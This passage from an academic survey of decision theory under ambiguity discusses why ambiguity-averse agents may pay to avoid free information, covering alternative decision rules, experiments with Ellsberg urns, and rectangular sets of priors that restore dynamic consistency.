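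To measure the value of information alone, one has to let the agent commit to a plan both with and without the signal. Information then can't make the agent worse off, because the agent can commit to ignoring the signal and so still has every plan that was available without it.

A modified urn problem shows the two values separately. The agent must choose between a bet on black or yellow, (1,0,1), and a bet on red, (0,1,0), and may first learn whether the ball is yellow. Without that information, it takes the first bet, worth 7/12. With the information and the power to commit, it could plan to take the first bet if the ball is yellow and bet on red otherwise. This plan gives (0,1,1), worth 2/3, so the information is worth 1/12. Without the power to commit, a full Bayesian agent will choose the first bet even after learning that the ball is not yellow, so it ends up with (1,0,1) again and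 loses the entire gain. Siniscalchi mentions another example in which the lack of commitment cancels only part of the gain.

Siniscalchi accepts the test of rationality but thinks Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply it too late. He argues that decision theorists should let people reconsider their preferences first, and then study the preferences that remain. In his view, if someone has thought about their inconsistency and kept it, a critic who calls it embarrassing is only expressing a different taste. He also sees no principled reason to treat a craving for cigarettes as legitimate but an inclination to bet on black as illegitimate, and he regards committing in advance against either as a sensible way to get what one currently prefers.

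This reply refutes the claim that ambiguity-averse agents dislike information as such. It is a weaker defence of the inconsistency, since it assumes that people will keep their inconsistent preferences after reflection. That is more plausible in the urn than in the matching example. In the urn, the bet on black is better if there are fewer than 40 red balls, so there is some reason for the later choice even from the earlier point of view. In the matching example, taking the sure 0.4 after both signals is exactly 0.1 worse than always betting, whatever the bias of coin Y. A person who sees this has a strong reason to reconsider either how they update or how they decide.

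### Rules that permit refusal without requiring it

Bradley and Steele would change the decision rule. They begin with three claims that seem to conflict: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, a rational agent may have a set of priors, and every plausible decision rule for such an agent allows it to do this. They resolve the conflict by weakening the first claim, so that a rule may permit an agent to avoid free evidence but must never require it.

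The rule they favour, also known as maximality, rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every prior. It often permits several options. In the matching example, it requires the bet if there is no signal, since the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 under every prior and the alternative is a sure 0.4. After either signal it permits both options, so the agent can't predict which it will choose if it looks at the signal.

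To handle this, Bradley and Steele give each option a set of possible expected utilities under each prior. If θ is 0.9, looking at the signal could lead to any of the four plans in the table above, which are worth 0.5, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.4. They rule out an option only if, under every prior, its best possible value is lower than the worst possible value of some alternative.

Under this definition, refusal is never the only permissible option. For any given prior, the permissible acts after each observation include the one that is best under that prior. The best possible value of looking under that prior is therefore no lower than the value in Good's theorem, which is at least as high as the value of refusing the information and deciding immediately.

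However, the definition gives the agent very broad permission to refuse. It never forces the agent into a bad choice, but it does little to prevent one. With θ at 0.9, the agent might look at the signal and then bet only after a mismatch, for an expected payoff of 0.25. It may therefore pay any fee up to 0.25 to avoid the signal, although the maxmin agent would pay only 0.1. The definition even lets an agent waste money when there is no signal. Before choosing between a bet on coin Y and a sure 0.4, the agent may throw away 0.05, because under one of the priors, betting on Y and losing the 0.05 is better than keeping the money and taking the 0.4.

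Bradley and Steele argue that no decision rule for sets of priors can rule out refusing free information. Such a rule must give up either a complete ranking of options or the independence axiom. Maxmin ranks all options but violates independence, and a strict reversal of the kind Wakker described then forces the agent to refuse information. Maximality keeps independence but leaves some options unranked, so it permits the agent to refuse without requiring it.

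Isaac Levi proposed a stricter alternative, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it is the best available under at least one prior in the set. Teddy Seidenfeld has examined how this rule deals with free evidence. Suppose that after a match the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or take a sure 0.4. The bets have expected payoffs of θ and 1 − θ, the larger of which is at least 0.5. The sure payment is therefore not best under any prior, and E-admissibility rejects it. Maxmin chooses it because each bet's worst-case expected payoff is 0.1, and maximality permits it because neither bet is better under every prior.

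If the agent could also toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets, it would have an option worth 0.5 for every θ. Maxmin would then choose that option, and maximality would rule out the sure payment. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that even with such mixtures, comparing options in pairs can fail to identify the ones that are best under some prior if the set of priors is not closed.

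When the only options are the bet on heads and the sure 0.4, E-admissibility also permits either choice after the signal. Bradley and Steele's extension of the rule to several stages likewise permits but never requires the agent to pay to avoid the signal.

### Trusting the later self or binding it

The updating rule is another possible source of the problem. Dilation in the matching example violates a natural principle of deference, under which an agent that is certain what range of probabilities it will have after learning more should adopt that range now. Bradley and Steele do not think dilation is a good reason to abandon full Bayesian updating. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, also keeps that rule and argues that the principle is too strong.

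Molinari's replacement concerns gambles instead of ranges. A gamble is desirable to an agent if it has a positive expected payoff under every prior. The agent trusts its better-informed self if it finds any gamble desirable on the supposition that this self does. Molinari proves that full Bayesian updating satisfies this condition, provided that every prior gives every state a positive probability. If a gamble has a positive expected payoff under every prior after each of several observations, it also has a positive expected payoff under every prior given only that one of those observations occurs. An agent with a set of priors therefore respects evidence in this sense, even if it would sometimes pay to avoid it.

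This kind of trust covers only judgements that hold under every prior. After a match or a mismatch, the bet on heads is better than the sure 0.4 under some priors and worse under others, so the agent has no such judgement to trust. It takes the 0.4 because of the maxmin rule, and its earlier self would pay to prevent that choice. Molinari acknowledges that supporters of maxmin may reject this notion of a desirable gamble, but thinks there are independent reasons to reject maxmin.

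Ye keeps the decision rule and the updating rule, but restricts the claim that evidence is valuable to resolute agents, who are certain to follow the plan they consider best in advance. Such an agent should prefer more informative evidence whenever the evidence is free. This is more general than Good's theorem, which compares looking with not looking but does not rank two free signals.

Ye defines one signal as more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second, but not the other way round. Ye proves that a more informative signal always makes at least as many plans available. For example, an agent might have a choice between a weather forecast that is right 90 percent of the time and one that is right 80 percent of the time. If it followed the less reliable forecast, it would carry an umbrella on 80 percent of wet days and 20 percent of dry ones. It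 can get the same result from the better forecast by carrying an umbrella with probability 7/8 when the forecast is rain and 1/8 when it is not. But it cannot use the worse forecast to carry an umbrella on 90 percent of wet days and only 10 percent of dry ones, as it could by following the better one.

For a resolute agent, having more plans to choose from can't make the best one worse. Ye's argument therefore works for most alternatives to expected utility, including many decision rules that use sets of priors. It mainly requires that a permissible option stay permissible when other options are removed.

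Ye takes no position on whether a rational agent should be resolute. In the matching example, a resolute agent takes a bet it currently values at 0.1 when it could have 0.4 for certain, which defenders of sophisticated choice consider irrational. An agent that would not take the bet after seeing the signal could use a device that places the bet before showing it the signal. A sophisticated agent that had to see the signal would pay up to 0.1 for such a device, the same amount it would pay to avoid seeing the signal.

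## What experiments with people show

When ambiguity-averse people learn something about the ball drawn from the urn, they must give up either dynamic consistency or consequentialism. Experimenters can see which by asking them to choose bets before and after a signal. Most of these experiments use a version of Ellsberg's urn. The original colours varied, but this section describes the first three experiments in the colours of the urn example. Subjects know how many balls are black, but not how many of the rest are red or yellow.

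### Bets before and after a signal

In *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs* (2000), Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues gave 106 economics students Ellsberg's two choices. They then told the students that the ball was not yellow and asked them to bet on black or red, with yellow paying nothing. Given this information, a full Bayesian agent bets on black and a maximum-likelihood agent bets on red. Of the 70 students who had made Ellsberg's choices, 42 chose black, 17 chose red, and 11 were indifferent or undecided. The prize of 1,000 francs was hypothetical.

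The 42 students who gave these answers may have been full Bayesians, or they may simply have kept to their original plan, since black is also the better bet in advance when yellow pays nothing. Researchers can tell which only by asking the same people what they would bet on if yellow also paid the prize. Someone keeping to the plan would then bet on red, while a full Bayesian would still bet on black.

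Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) asked both questions in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*. Their 90 participants, nearly all students, were shown a bucket with 10 black balls and 20 red or yellow ones, and could win €4 on each bet. They made Ellsberg's two choices, then made both again supposing that the ball was not yellow. The analysis excluded six people who reported no preference in at least one choice. Of the remaining 84, 46 were ambiguity-averse. Supposing the ball was not yellow, these 46 bet as follows.

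| Bet if yellow pays 0 | Bet if yellow pays €4 | Behaviour this fits | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Full Bayesian updating | 29 |
| Red | Red | Maximum-likelihood updating | 6 |
| Black | Red | Keeping both plans | 6 |
| Red | Black | Neither principle | 5 |

Of the 46 subjects, 35 were consequentialist and abandoned a plan, while only six kept both plans. Random answers would be consequentialist more often than dynamically consistent, because two of the four patterns are consequentialist and only one is dynamically consistent. But the consequentialist share was 76 percent, well above the 50 percent expected from random answers, and the dynamically consistent share was 13 percent, below the expected 25 percent. Ellsberg's static choices also don't reveal every departure from expected utility. Of the 32 subjects who looked neutral towards ambiguity, 11 violated at least one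 of the two principles after receiving the signal.

The subjects in this experiment only imagined the signal. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, gave 157 people in Rotterdam a real signal. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards, and each hundred had the same mix of colours, with 33 black cards and 67 that were red or yellow. Each subject named one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of €10. The subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again.

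Before the signal, people can hedge. Someone who names red for odd cards and yellow for even ones wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, because every red card missing from the odd half means one more yellow card in the even half. Naming black for both wins on only 66. Once they learn that the card is odd, the hedge no longer helps, because anywhere from 1 to 67 of the 100 odd cards could be red, while 33 are black.

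Of the 51 ambiguity-averse subjects, 22 chose a hedge of this kind. After the signal, 17 of those 22 switched to black and four kept their colour. Among all 51, 47 percent violated dynamic consistency and 26 percent violated consequentialism.

The 47 percent figure probably understates how readily people drop their plans. Many ambiguity-averse subjects chose black for both kinds of card at first, even though the hedge wins on one more card, and then stayed with black. They count as having kept both principles, but Bleichrodt and colleagues think they were taking a shortcut to avoid ambiguity rather than sticking to a plan. If these subjects don't count as consistent, only 17.6 percent of the ambiguity-averse subjects kept to a plan, which is close to what Dominiak and colleagues found.

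However, one card in 200 is worth only 5 cents, so none of these choices cost the subjects much. The test of consequentialism also compares bets on two bags filled by different people, so a subject with different beliefs about the two bags could fail the test without caring about outcomes that were no longer possible.

The subjects also did not know that they would choose twice, so they could not plan for a change of mind. Those who switched could have been naive, or they could have been people who would have planned carefully with more warning. Georgalos (2021) studies such planning experimentally in *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity*.

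### When people draw conclusions about the source

The support for full Bayesian updating comes from signals that reveal little about the urn. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this matters, citing Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's distinction between focusing existing beliefs on the cases that remain and learning something new about the source. Full Bayesian updating suits focusing, while maximum-likelihood updating suits learning about the source.

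In *Updating ambiguous beliefs in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis and colleagues had subjects take turns predicting the value of a good. Each subject stated a belief after seeing what the previous subject did, and again after receiving a private signal. Subjects gave the signal the weight that Bayes' rule requires when it agreed with their first belief, but too much weight when it disagreed.

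A single prior can't explain this asymmetry, but a generalised form of maximum-likelihood updating can if subjects are unsure how rational their predecessors are. A contradictory signal makes it more likely that the predecessor acted badly. A subject who responds by dropping the priors that put more weight on the predecessor being rational will rely more on the signal.

People also depart further from Bayes' rule when they don't know how accurate a signal is. Epstein and Halevy (2023) found this in *Hard-to-Interpret Signals* by comparing a group whose signals had a known accuracy with a group whose signals were ambiguous.

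### A message that may be false

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, tested dilation with essentially the matching example. A computer drew a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours, and subjects could bet $20 on either colour. The computer then named a colour. Whether this was correct depended on a chip from a bag with an unknown mix of two kinds. The ball corresponds to the fair coin X and the chip to coin Y, and the computer's message reveals only how the two are related.

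A maxmin agent that cared only about expected money, and thought the chance of a truthful message could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, would value the bet at $10 before the message and $2 after either message. This holds under both full Bayesian and maximum-likelihood updating.

Shishkin and Ortoleva analyzed 89 subjects, of whom 35 were ambiguity-averse. Among these 35, the median change in value was zero, 57 percent reported the same value as before, and 31 percent reported a lower one. Once two outliers were set aside, more strongly ambiguity-averse subjects did not reliably react more.

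Before seeing a message, subjects also said how much prize money they would give up to get it or avoid it. About half of the ambiguity-averse subjects valued the message at zero, and 37 percent gave it a negative value. But 43 percent of the ambiguity-neutral subjects also gave it a negative value, although the theory predicts that they would be indifferent, so it's hard to attribute the negative values to ambiguity aversion.

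One explanation is that people carry out the plan they would have made in advance, which is to bet on a colour whatever the message. Shishkin and Ortoleva also see support for the idea behind Gul and Pesendorfer's proxy rule, although its formula doesn't apply to these beliefs. Or people may use one of the standard rules but first decide whether a message is worth processing, ignoring it if it could only hurt them.

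Inattention seems a less likely explanation, because subjects had to click on the colour the computer named, and 59 percent of the 17 ambiguity-seeking subjects valued the bet more highly after the message, as the theory predicts. But that group is small, and the experimenters used the same answer to classify people and to measure their reaction, so an error in that answer could produce part of the effect.

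Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022) found a relation between people's ambiguity attitudes and their reactions to messages of ambiguous reliability. Their design had three messages, one of which was informative, so it did not test dilation directly.

### Giving up money for a bet without information

Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, found much stronger reactions to a signal that was certainly true. They used two urns with the same description. Each held 5 green balls marked 1, 5 blue balls marked 2, and 11 balls that were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4. A bet on "3 or 4" wins with probability 11/21, however those 11 balls are split. But a green ball wins only if it is marked 3, and a blue ball only if it is marked 4, so learning either colour dilates the probability of winning from 11/21 to a range of 0 to 11/16.

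The 115 participants first chose whether to bet on the low or the high numbers for an urn whose ball they had not seen. A winning bet paid €10 and a losing one €4. They then chose between low and high numbers for the other urn after seeing the colour of its ball, with every payoff €0.50 higher. Finally, they chose which of their two bets to keep. Seventy-one of them (62 percent) kept the bet they had made without information and gave up the extra €0.50. Thirty of the 39 ambiguity-averse participants did so.

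A maxmin agent could plausibly make a sacrifice of this size. If the agent thinks that between 4 and 7 of the 11 uncertain balls are green, it needs a €0.48 bonus to accept the bet with information. If it considers every split possible, it needs about €1.27.

Ambiguity aversion explains only part of the result, because 37 of the 68 ambiguity-neutral participants also gave up the bonus. Theory ties a negative value of information to ambiguity attitude, most recently in Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025), *Value of Partial Information*, so something else must have influenced them. The published version of the experiment, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2023), *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, reports that a wish to avoid complexity cannot explain the findings.

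It is also a stretch to call this refusing information, because participants had already seen the colour when they made the last choice. They were choosing between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, and preferring known odds takes no foresight. Kops and Pasichnichenko argue that, by symmetry, participants would have made the same choice after the other colour, and infer from this that the information has negative value. But only a sophisticated agent would draw that conclusion in advance and pay not to see the colour.

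Participants who gave up the bonus were not significantly more likely to switch between low and high numbers after learning the colour (39 percent against 30 percent of the others). This is only weak evidence against the theory, because a maxmin agent with a fairly narrow set of priors still prefers the high numbers after either colour but values that bet less than before. It can therefore dislike the information without changing its bet.

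Maxmin with full Bayesian updating is hard to reconcile with the combined results of the two dilation experiments. In both, the signal dilates an exact probability, so the theory predicts the same reaction to both. But people apparently react when a true signal ruins a hedge, as it did with the odd and even cards, and mostly don't react when the signal itself may be false. Kops and Pasichnichenko's published results fit this pattern, since information of ambiguous reliability did not reproduce their effect.

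The way experimenters pay people may distort some of these figures. Suppose only one of Ellsberg's two choices counts, and a fair draw decides which. If α is the probability of drawing red, someone who bets on red in one choice and on black or yellow in the other wins with probability ½α + ½(1 − α) = ½. Ellsberg's usual choices also give ½(1/3) + ½(2/3) = ½. An ambiguity-averse person who sees the two choices as one problem therefore has no reason to choose as Ellsberg predicted, and the experimenter may misclassify them. Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, ran experiments with more than 400 subjects and concluded that about half of the ambiguity-averse ones treated the choices as one problem.

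### From how people choose to how an agent should

When ambiguity-averse people bet on an urn and then learn part of the outcome, they usually drop their plan and keep consequentialism. Economists who want to predict behaviour should probably model them that way. But this isn't a reason to design an agent that abandons its plans, because the fact that most people do so doesn't make it a good idea.

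None of these experimenters explained the inconsistency to their subjects and then let them choose again, so the experiments don't show which choices people would stand by. They would be more relevant to designing agents if they did. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's dispute with Siniscalchi depended on whether people would keep their inconsistent preferences after someone explained the consequences.

The nearest evidence comes from Dominiak and colleagues, who measured people's confidence by asking how strongly they preferred each option. Those who violated dynamic consistency, consequentialism or both lost more confidence after the signal than those who satisfied both. They may have suspected something was wrong with their answers, or only found the later questions harder. Even if the result were clear, a designer would still have to choose the agent's set of priors, its updating rule and whether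 it keeps to its plans, whereas the subjects brought their existing habits of updating to the laboratory.

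## Rectangular sets of priors and recursive evaluation

A designer who wants an ambiguity-averse agent to keep to its plans can restrict the set of priors it starts with. If the set is rectangular, a maxmin agent that uses full Bayesian updating satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Epstein and Schneider developed this approach and credit Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker with an earlier version for a special case.

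### Recombining the priors

Rectangularity is always relative to a fixed sequence of observations. Suppose first that there is only one observation, which tells the agent which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has occurred. Every prior p then has two parts: the probabilities p(Eₖ) of the observations, and the conditional probabilities p(· | Eₖ) that follow each of them. One can recombine priors by taking the first part from one prior and the conditional probabilities from others, with a different prior for each observation if desired. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, write the set of all such recombinations as

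$$r(C)=\Big\{\sum_{k} p_0(E_k)\,p_k(\cdot\mid E_k)\ :\ p_0,p_1,\dots,p_n\in C\Big\}.$$

This is the rectangular hull of C, and C is rectangular if it equals its hull. The hull always contains C, since recombining a prior with itself gives the same prior. It adds only new combinations of the observation probabilities and posteriors that the priors in C already give.

With several observations, the same condition applies at every point in the sequence. The set must contain every combination of the probabilities for the next observation with the conditional probabilities that follow it. Epstein and Schneider show that a modeller can choose the one-step probabilities freely, and that each choice produces exactly one rectangular set.

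In one of their examples, a quantity rises or falls by 1 in each period, and the agent has only a range for the probability of a rise, say 0.4 to 0.6. The rectangular set includes processes in which this probability changes between periods or depends on earlier outcomes. Over two periods, the probability of one rise and one fall can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. If the agent were sure that the same unknown probability applied in both periods, the range would be only 0.48 to 0.5, and the set would not be rectangular.

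### Why the worst case now separates

For a general set of priors, one prior has to supply both the probabilities of the observations and everything that follows them. In a rectangular set, these parts vary independently. Therefore

$$\min_{p\in C}\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]=\min_{p_0,\dots,p_n\in C}\ \sum_k p_0(E_k)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_k}[u(f)\mid E_k]=\min_{p_0\in C}\ \sum_k p_0(E_k)\ \min_{p_k\in C}\mathbb{E}_{p_k}[u(f)\mid E_k].$$

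The first step is the definition of rectangularity. The second holds because the weights p₀(Eₖ) are never negative and each pₖ appears in only one term, so one can minimize each term separately. One can therefore find the worst-case value of the whole plan by finding the worst-case value after each observation, then minimizing the expectation of these values over the possible probabilities of the observations.

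Dynamic consistency follows if every prior gives every observation a positive probability. Suppose f and g have the same payoffs outside E₁, and f has a better worst case than g after E₁. Let p₀ minimize the last expression for f. With the same p₀, the expression for g is lower, because only the term for E₁ has changed and its weight is positive. The minimum for g is no higher than this value, so f is also better in advance. Consequentialism holds because the worst case after E₁ depends only on payoffs in E₁.

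The converse is also true if dynamic consistency covers all acts. In *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017) prove it by replacing an act's payoffs after each observation with a sure payoff that the agent would then find equally good. A dynamically consistent agent is indifferent in advance between the new act and the original. The agent's value for every act therefore equals the last expression above, which is also the maxmin value over the hull. Since Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that only one closed, convex set can represent a maxmin agent's preferences, the agent's set must be the hull.

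For longer sequences, the agent can apply the same formula repeatedly. If f pays fₜ in period t and the agent discounts the future by a factor β, Epstein and Schneider's recursion is

$$V_t(f)=\min_{m\in C_t^{+1}}\ \mathbb{E}_m\big[u(f_t)+\beta\,V_{t+1}(f)\big],$$

where the set under the minimum contains the possible probabilities for the next observation, given everything observed so far. The agent starts from the last period and works backwards, as an expected-utility agent would. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) examines the corresponding condition for planning with uncertain transition probabilities.

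Rectangularity also removes most of the disagreement about how to update. Kovach notes that full Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and partial Bayesian updating give the same posteriors when the set of priors is rectangular. The priors that gave the observation its highest probability include every conditional distribution found in the full set, so an agent that keeps only those priors loses no posteriors.

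### The urn: known odds become ambiguous

In the urn example, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 7/12 to 3/4, and the probability of black after "not yellow" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. In the original set, the number of red balls determines both probabilities. The hull lets them vary independently, so the probability of black can be as low as 7/12 × 4/9 = 7/27 or as high as 3/4 × 4/7 = 3/7, although the agent knows that exactly 40 of the 120 balls are black.

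| Bet | Payoffs (black, red, yellow) | Value over the original set | Value over the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (1,0,0) | 1/3 | 7/27 |
| Red | (0,1,0) | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Red or yellow | (0,1,1) | 2/3 | 4/7 |
| Black or yellow | (1,0,1) | 7/12 | 7/12 |

Only the two bets with known odds lose value. The bet on red or yellow falls below the bet on black or yellow, so the second of Ellsberg's choices disappears. The range for black is slightly wider than the range for red, which is still 1/4 to 5/12.

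The worst case for red or yellow combines the probability of yellow from the urn with 30 yellow balls and the ratio of black to red from the urn with 30 red balls. No single urn has both, because 40 black, 30 red and 30 yellow balls make only 100.

After "not yellow", the agent has the same posteriors as before and still bets on black. The hull removes the inconsistency by changing the agent's earlier preference to match its later one. When yellow pays 1, the agent now plans to bet on black and does so. The trader who sold a naive agent two exchanges that cancelled out can't sell this agent the first one, because it no longer prefers (0,1,1) to (1,0,1). But under the original set, its guarantee is still 7/12 instead of 2/3, and 7/12 is also what the naive agent ended up with before paying the trader's fees.

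One might hope to avoid this by choosing a smaller rectangular set in which black always has probability 1/3. Riedel and colleagues show that this is impossible unless the set contains only one prior. Combining the probability of "not yellow" under α with the conditional probabilities under α′ gives black a probability of

$$\Big(\tfrac13+\alpha\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{1+3\alpha'}=\frac13\cdot\frac{1+3\alpha}{1+3\alpha'},$$

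which is 1/3 only if α = α′. If an agent will learn whether the ball is yellow and insists on both the known probability and a rectangular set, it can't be averse to the ambiguity in this urn at all.

### The matching example: ignorance loses its value

In the matching example, the fair coin X has a probability θ of heads after a match and 1 − θ after a mismatch, and the original set uses the same θ in both cases. The hull allows a value θ₁ after a match and a different value θ₂ after a mismatch. Since a match still has probability 1/2, this gives

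$$P(X\text{ heads})=\tfrac12\,\theta_1+\tfrac12\,(1-\theta_2).$$

This ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 before the agent has seen anything. At the lower end, where θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 0.9, the coins are independent, X lands heads with probability 0.1, and Y is fair, so the worst case in effect swaps the coins.

The agent now values a bet on heads at 0.1 from the start and takes the sure 0.4 with or without the signal, so it would no longer pay to avoid the signal. More generally, the argument behind Good's theorem works again for a rectangular set, because the agent can compare worst cases one observation at a time and add them up with any weights. Riedel and colleagues therefore conclude that information never has negative value.

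In this example, though, the agent stops avoiding information only because deciding without it has become just as bad. The agent gives up 0.1 whatever the true bias of Y is. The sophisticated agent with the original set does better if it can avoid the signal for less than 0.1.

The agent must also use the hull whether or not it will see the signal. If it went back to the original set whenever it declined the signal, it would again be willing to pay not to see the signal.

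### A different hull for each sequence of observations

The matching example has several hulls, depending on what the agent expects to observe and in what order.

| Observations, in order | Probability that X lands heads | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Both coins at once | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin Y, then coin X | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Coin X, then coin Y | 1/2 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Whether they match, then coin X | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1/2 |

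By the end of every sequence, the agent knows how both coins landed. If it sees Y first, the original set is already rectangular, because X has probability 1/2 however Y lands. If it sees X first, the hull lets Y's bias depend on how X landed, so the probability of a match becomes ambiguous.

Similarly, in the urn example, if the agent will learn whether the ball is black instead of whether it is yellow, every prior gives black the same probability, 1/3, and the original set is rectangular. The agent can then make both of Ellsberg's choices and remain consistent. Epstein and Schneider point out that the hull for the yellow signal is not rectangular for the black signal.

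No set with more than one prior can be rectangular for every sequence of information. Lim uses a 2018 result by Andrew Ellis to derive one such limit for agents that learn about an unknown parameter from data. If every possible observation has positive probability under every parameter value, a set of priors over the parameter and the data can be rectangular both for an agent that sees the data first and for one that learns the parameter first only if the agent started with a single prior over the parameter. This is a problem for an agent that can choose what to observe, because each choice may require a different set.

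### A description of the world or of the agent

Epstein and Schneider concede that the urn is a problem for their approach. They conclude from it that dynamic consistency is questionable in some settings, especially when people have firm intuitions about bets that the next observation will not settle. They think the approach suits most models in macroeconomics and finance, which usually describe uncertainty one step at a time.

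Epstein and Schneider also defend the hull when the agent starts with a set that is not rectangular, such as all models within a certain Kullback-Leibler divergence of a reference model. They distinguish the set of models the agent considers possible from the set that represents its preferences. Only the second reflects the agent's reasoning about its future choices, and the hull is the smallest enlargement of the first that lets the agent reason backwards from those choices. An agent can therefore use the hull for the urn without believing that there might be 51 black balls.

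Riedel and colleagues formalize this distinction by treating the agent's information and its chosen priors as separate sets. They call the extra priors "overselection" and see them as a sign of sophistication, since the agent adjusts its preferences to avoid a conflict it can foresee. They limit the adjustment with an axiom about acts whose payoffs the next observation will fully determine. If one such act is at least as good as another under every distribution the information allows, the agent must rank it at least as high. Together with dynamic consistency and a condition for precise information, this axiom keeps the chosen priors inside the hull. It doesn't require them to match the known probability of black, because learning whether the ball is yellow does not determine the payoff of a bet on black.

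Bastianello and colleagues recommend the hull to a committee of experts that judges each policy by its most pessimistic forecast, such as epidemiologists advising on a lockdown. The committee adds imaginary experts who combine the real experts' opinions. The enlarged committee must still agree on two kinds of comparison wherever the real experts were unanimous: those between a sure payoff and a bet on the coming observation, and those the experts will make after that observation. The hull is the largest set that meets both requirements, and it prevents the committee from choosing a policy it is bound to regret.

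But enlarging the committee can overturn other unanimous judgements. In Bastianello and colleagues' version of the urn, one third of the balls are red and between one sixth and one half are blue. All the experts agree that a bet on blue or green wins with probability 2/3. The enlarged committee values that bet at 4/9, less than the 1/2 it assigns to a bet on red or green.

Using the rectangular hull does the most damage when the agent knows nothing about how an observation relates to its target. In Grünwald and Halpern's example, a doctor doesn't know how a disease relates to patients' addresses. If the doctor will learn a patient's address, the hull contains every possible distribution. The doctor should then guess at random even before learning the address, however rare the disease is known to be.

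If the hull represents the agent's preferences, the agent need not hold false beliefs, but these choices are no better. Riedel and colleagues give a related reason not to adopt the hull automatically. An agent that always does so will treat different information alike whenever the hulls are the same. Suppose, for example, that Y is known to be fair and X has an unknown chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. The hull for the matching signal is the same as when X is the fair coin and Y the unknown one, so the agent would pay no more for a bet on a fair coin than for a bet on a coin it knows almost nothing about.

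### When the extra priors are acceptable

Statisticians face the same choice when they use sets of priors. They can choose a whole decision rule in advance to minimize its worst expected loss over the set, or wait for the data and minimize the worst expected loss over the updated set. Lim proves that when all the priors assign the same probabilities to the data, waiting is equivalent to choosing a rule in advance over the rectangular hull of the set. Waiting then amounts to adopting the extra priors in the hull.

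Lim distinguishes two ways the hull can enlarge the original set. First, when the data cannot distinguish between certain possibilities, the hull lets their relative probabilities depend on which data are observed. Lim accepts this as caution, because no data could show it to be wrong. Second, the hull may add beliefs about the parameter itself that the original set excluded, which Lim thinks caution cannot justify.

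In Lim's policy example, the agent is sure that the average effect is zero, so approving the policy is worth 0. Suppose a study will, with probability p, correctly identify whether the policy is harmful. Approving the policy whatever the study finds is then worth 1 − 2p over the hull. This value is 0 if the study is pure noise, −1/2 if p is 3/4, and −1 if the study is always right. The agent becomes more pessimistic about the same policy only because it expects better evidence.

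Lim's condition for updating every prior requires the uncertainty to be separate for each group the data cannot distinguish. When it holds, a more informative study is always at least as valuable as a less informative one. The matching example fails the condition because the same θ governs what follows a match and what follows a mismatch.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) starts instead from the choice the agent makes after seeing the data. It specifies probabilities for the data and, for each possible result, a set of beliefs the agent expects to use. This set may be a confidence region instead of a set of Bayesian posteriors. An imaginary opponent sees the data and then picks the worst belief from the set for that result. Such criteria agree with the agent's later choices by construction, so its caution depends entirely on which sets it expects to use.

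### Beyond maxmin

Economists have looked for counterparts of rectangularity in other theories of ambiguity aversion. None of these counterparts can restore both of Ellsberg's choices in the dynamic urn, because the conflict with the sure-thing principle does not depend on maxmin. But they show which other attitudes to ambiguity are compatible with recursive evaluation.

Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2005), in *Dynamic Variational Preferences*, study agents that consider every distribution but attach a cost c(p) to each, so that

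$$V(f)=\min_p\big\{\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]+c(p)\big\}.$$

Maxmin is the case where the cost is zero inside C and infinite outside it. One can imagine an opponent who pays the cost in order to choose the distribution that hurts the agent most. The agent is dynamically consistent if it updates by Bayes' rule and the opponent cannot save money by choosing one distribution now and switching to different conditional probabilities later. Without discounting, this "no-gain condition" is

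$$c(q)=\min_{p}\Big\{c(p)+\sum_k q(E_k)\,c_k\big(q(\cdot\mid E_k)\big)\Big\},$$

where p must give the observations the same probabilities as q, and cₖ is the cost function after Eₖ. For maxmin, the condition reduces to rectangularity.

Multiplier preferences, which macroeconomists use to model distrust of a reference model, satisfy the condition. The penalty they place on a prior is λ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model, and this divergence is the sum of a term for the observation and a term for what follows. But an agent with these preferences ranks acts by the expected value of −exp(−u/λ) under the reference model, so it behaves like an expected-utility agent on the four bets in the urn and cannot make Ellsberg's choices even without a signal. Mean-variance preferences, which are common in finance, fail the condition.

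In the smooth ambiguity model, the agent has probabilities π over the possible distributions and values an act at

$$V(f)=\int \phi\big(\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]\big)\,\pi(dp),$$

where a concave φ makes it averse to ambiguity. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, examine a signal with two possible observations, each leaving at least two states open. Under some technical conditions, they find that the agent can satisfy both demands in only three cases. There may be no ambiguity about the observation, or none about what follows it. Otherwise φ must be exponential, and the agent must rank acts after an observation in the same way whatever probability that observation had.

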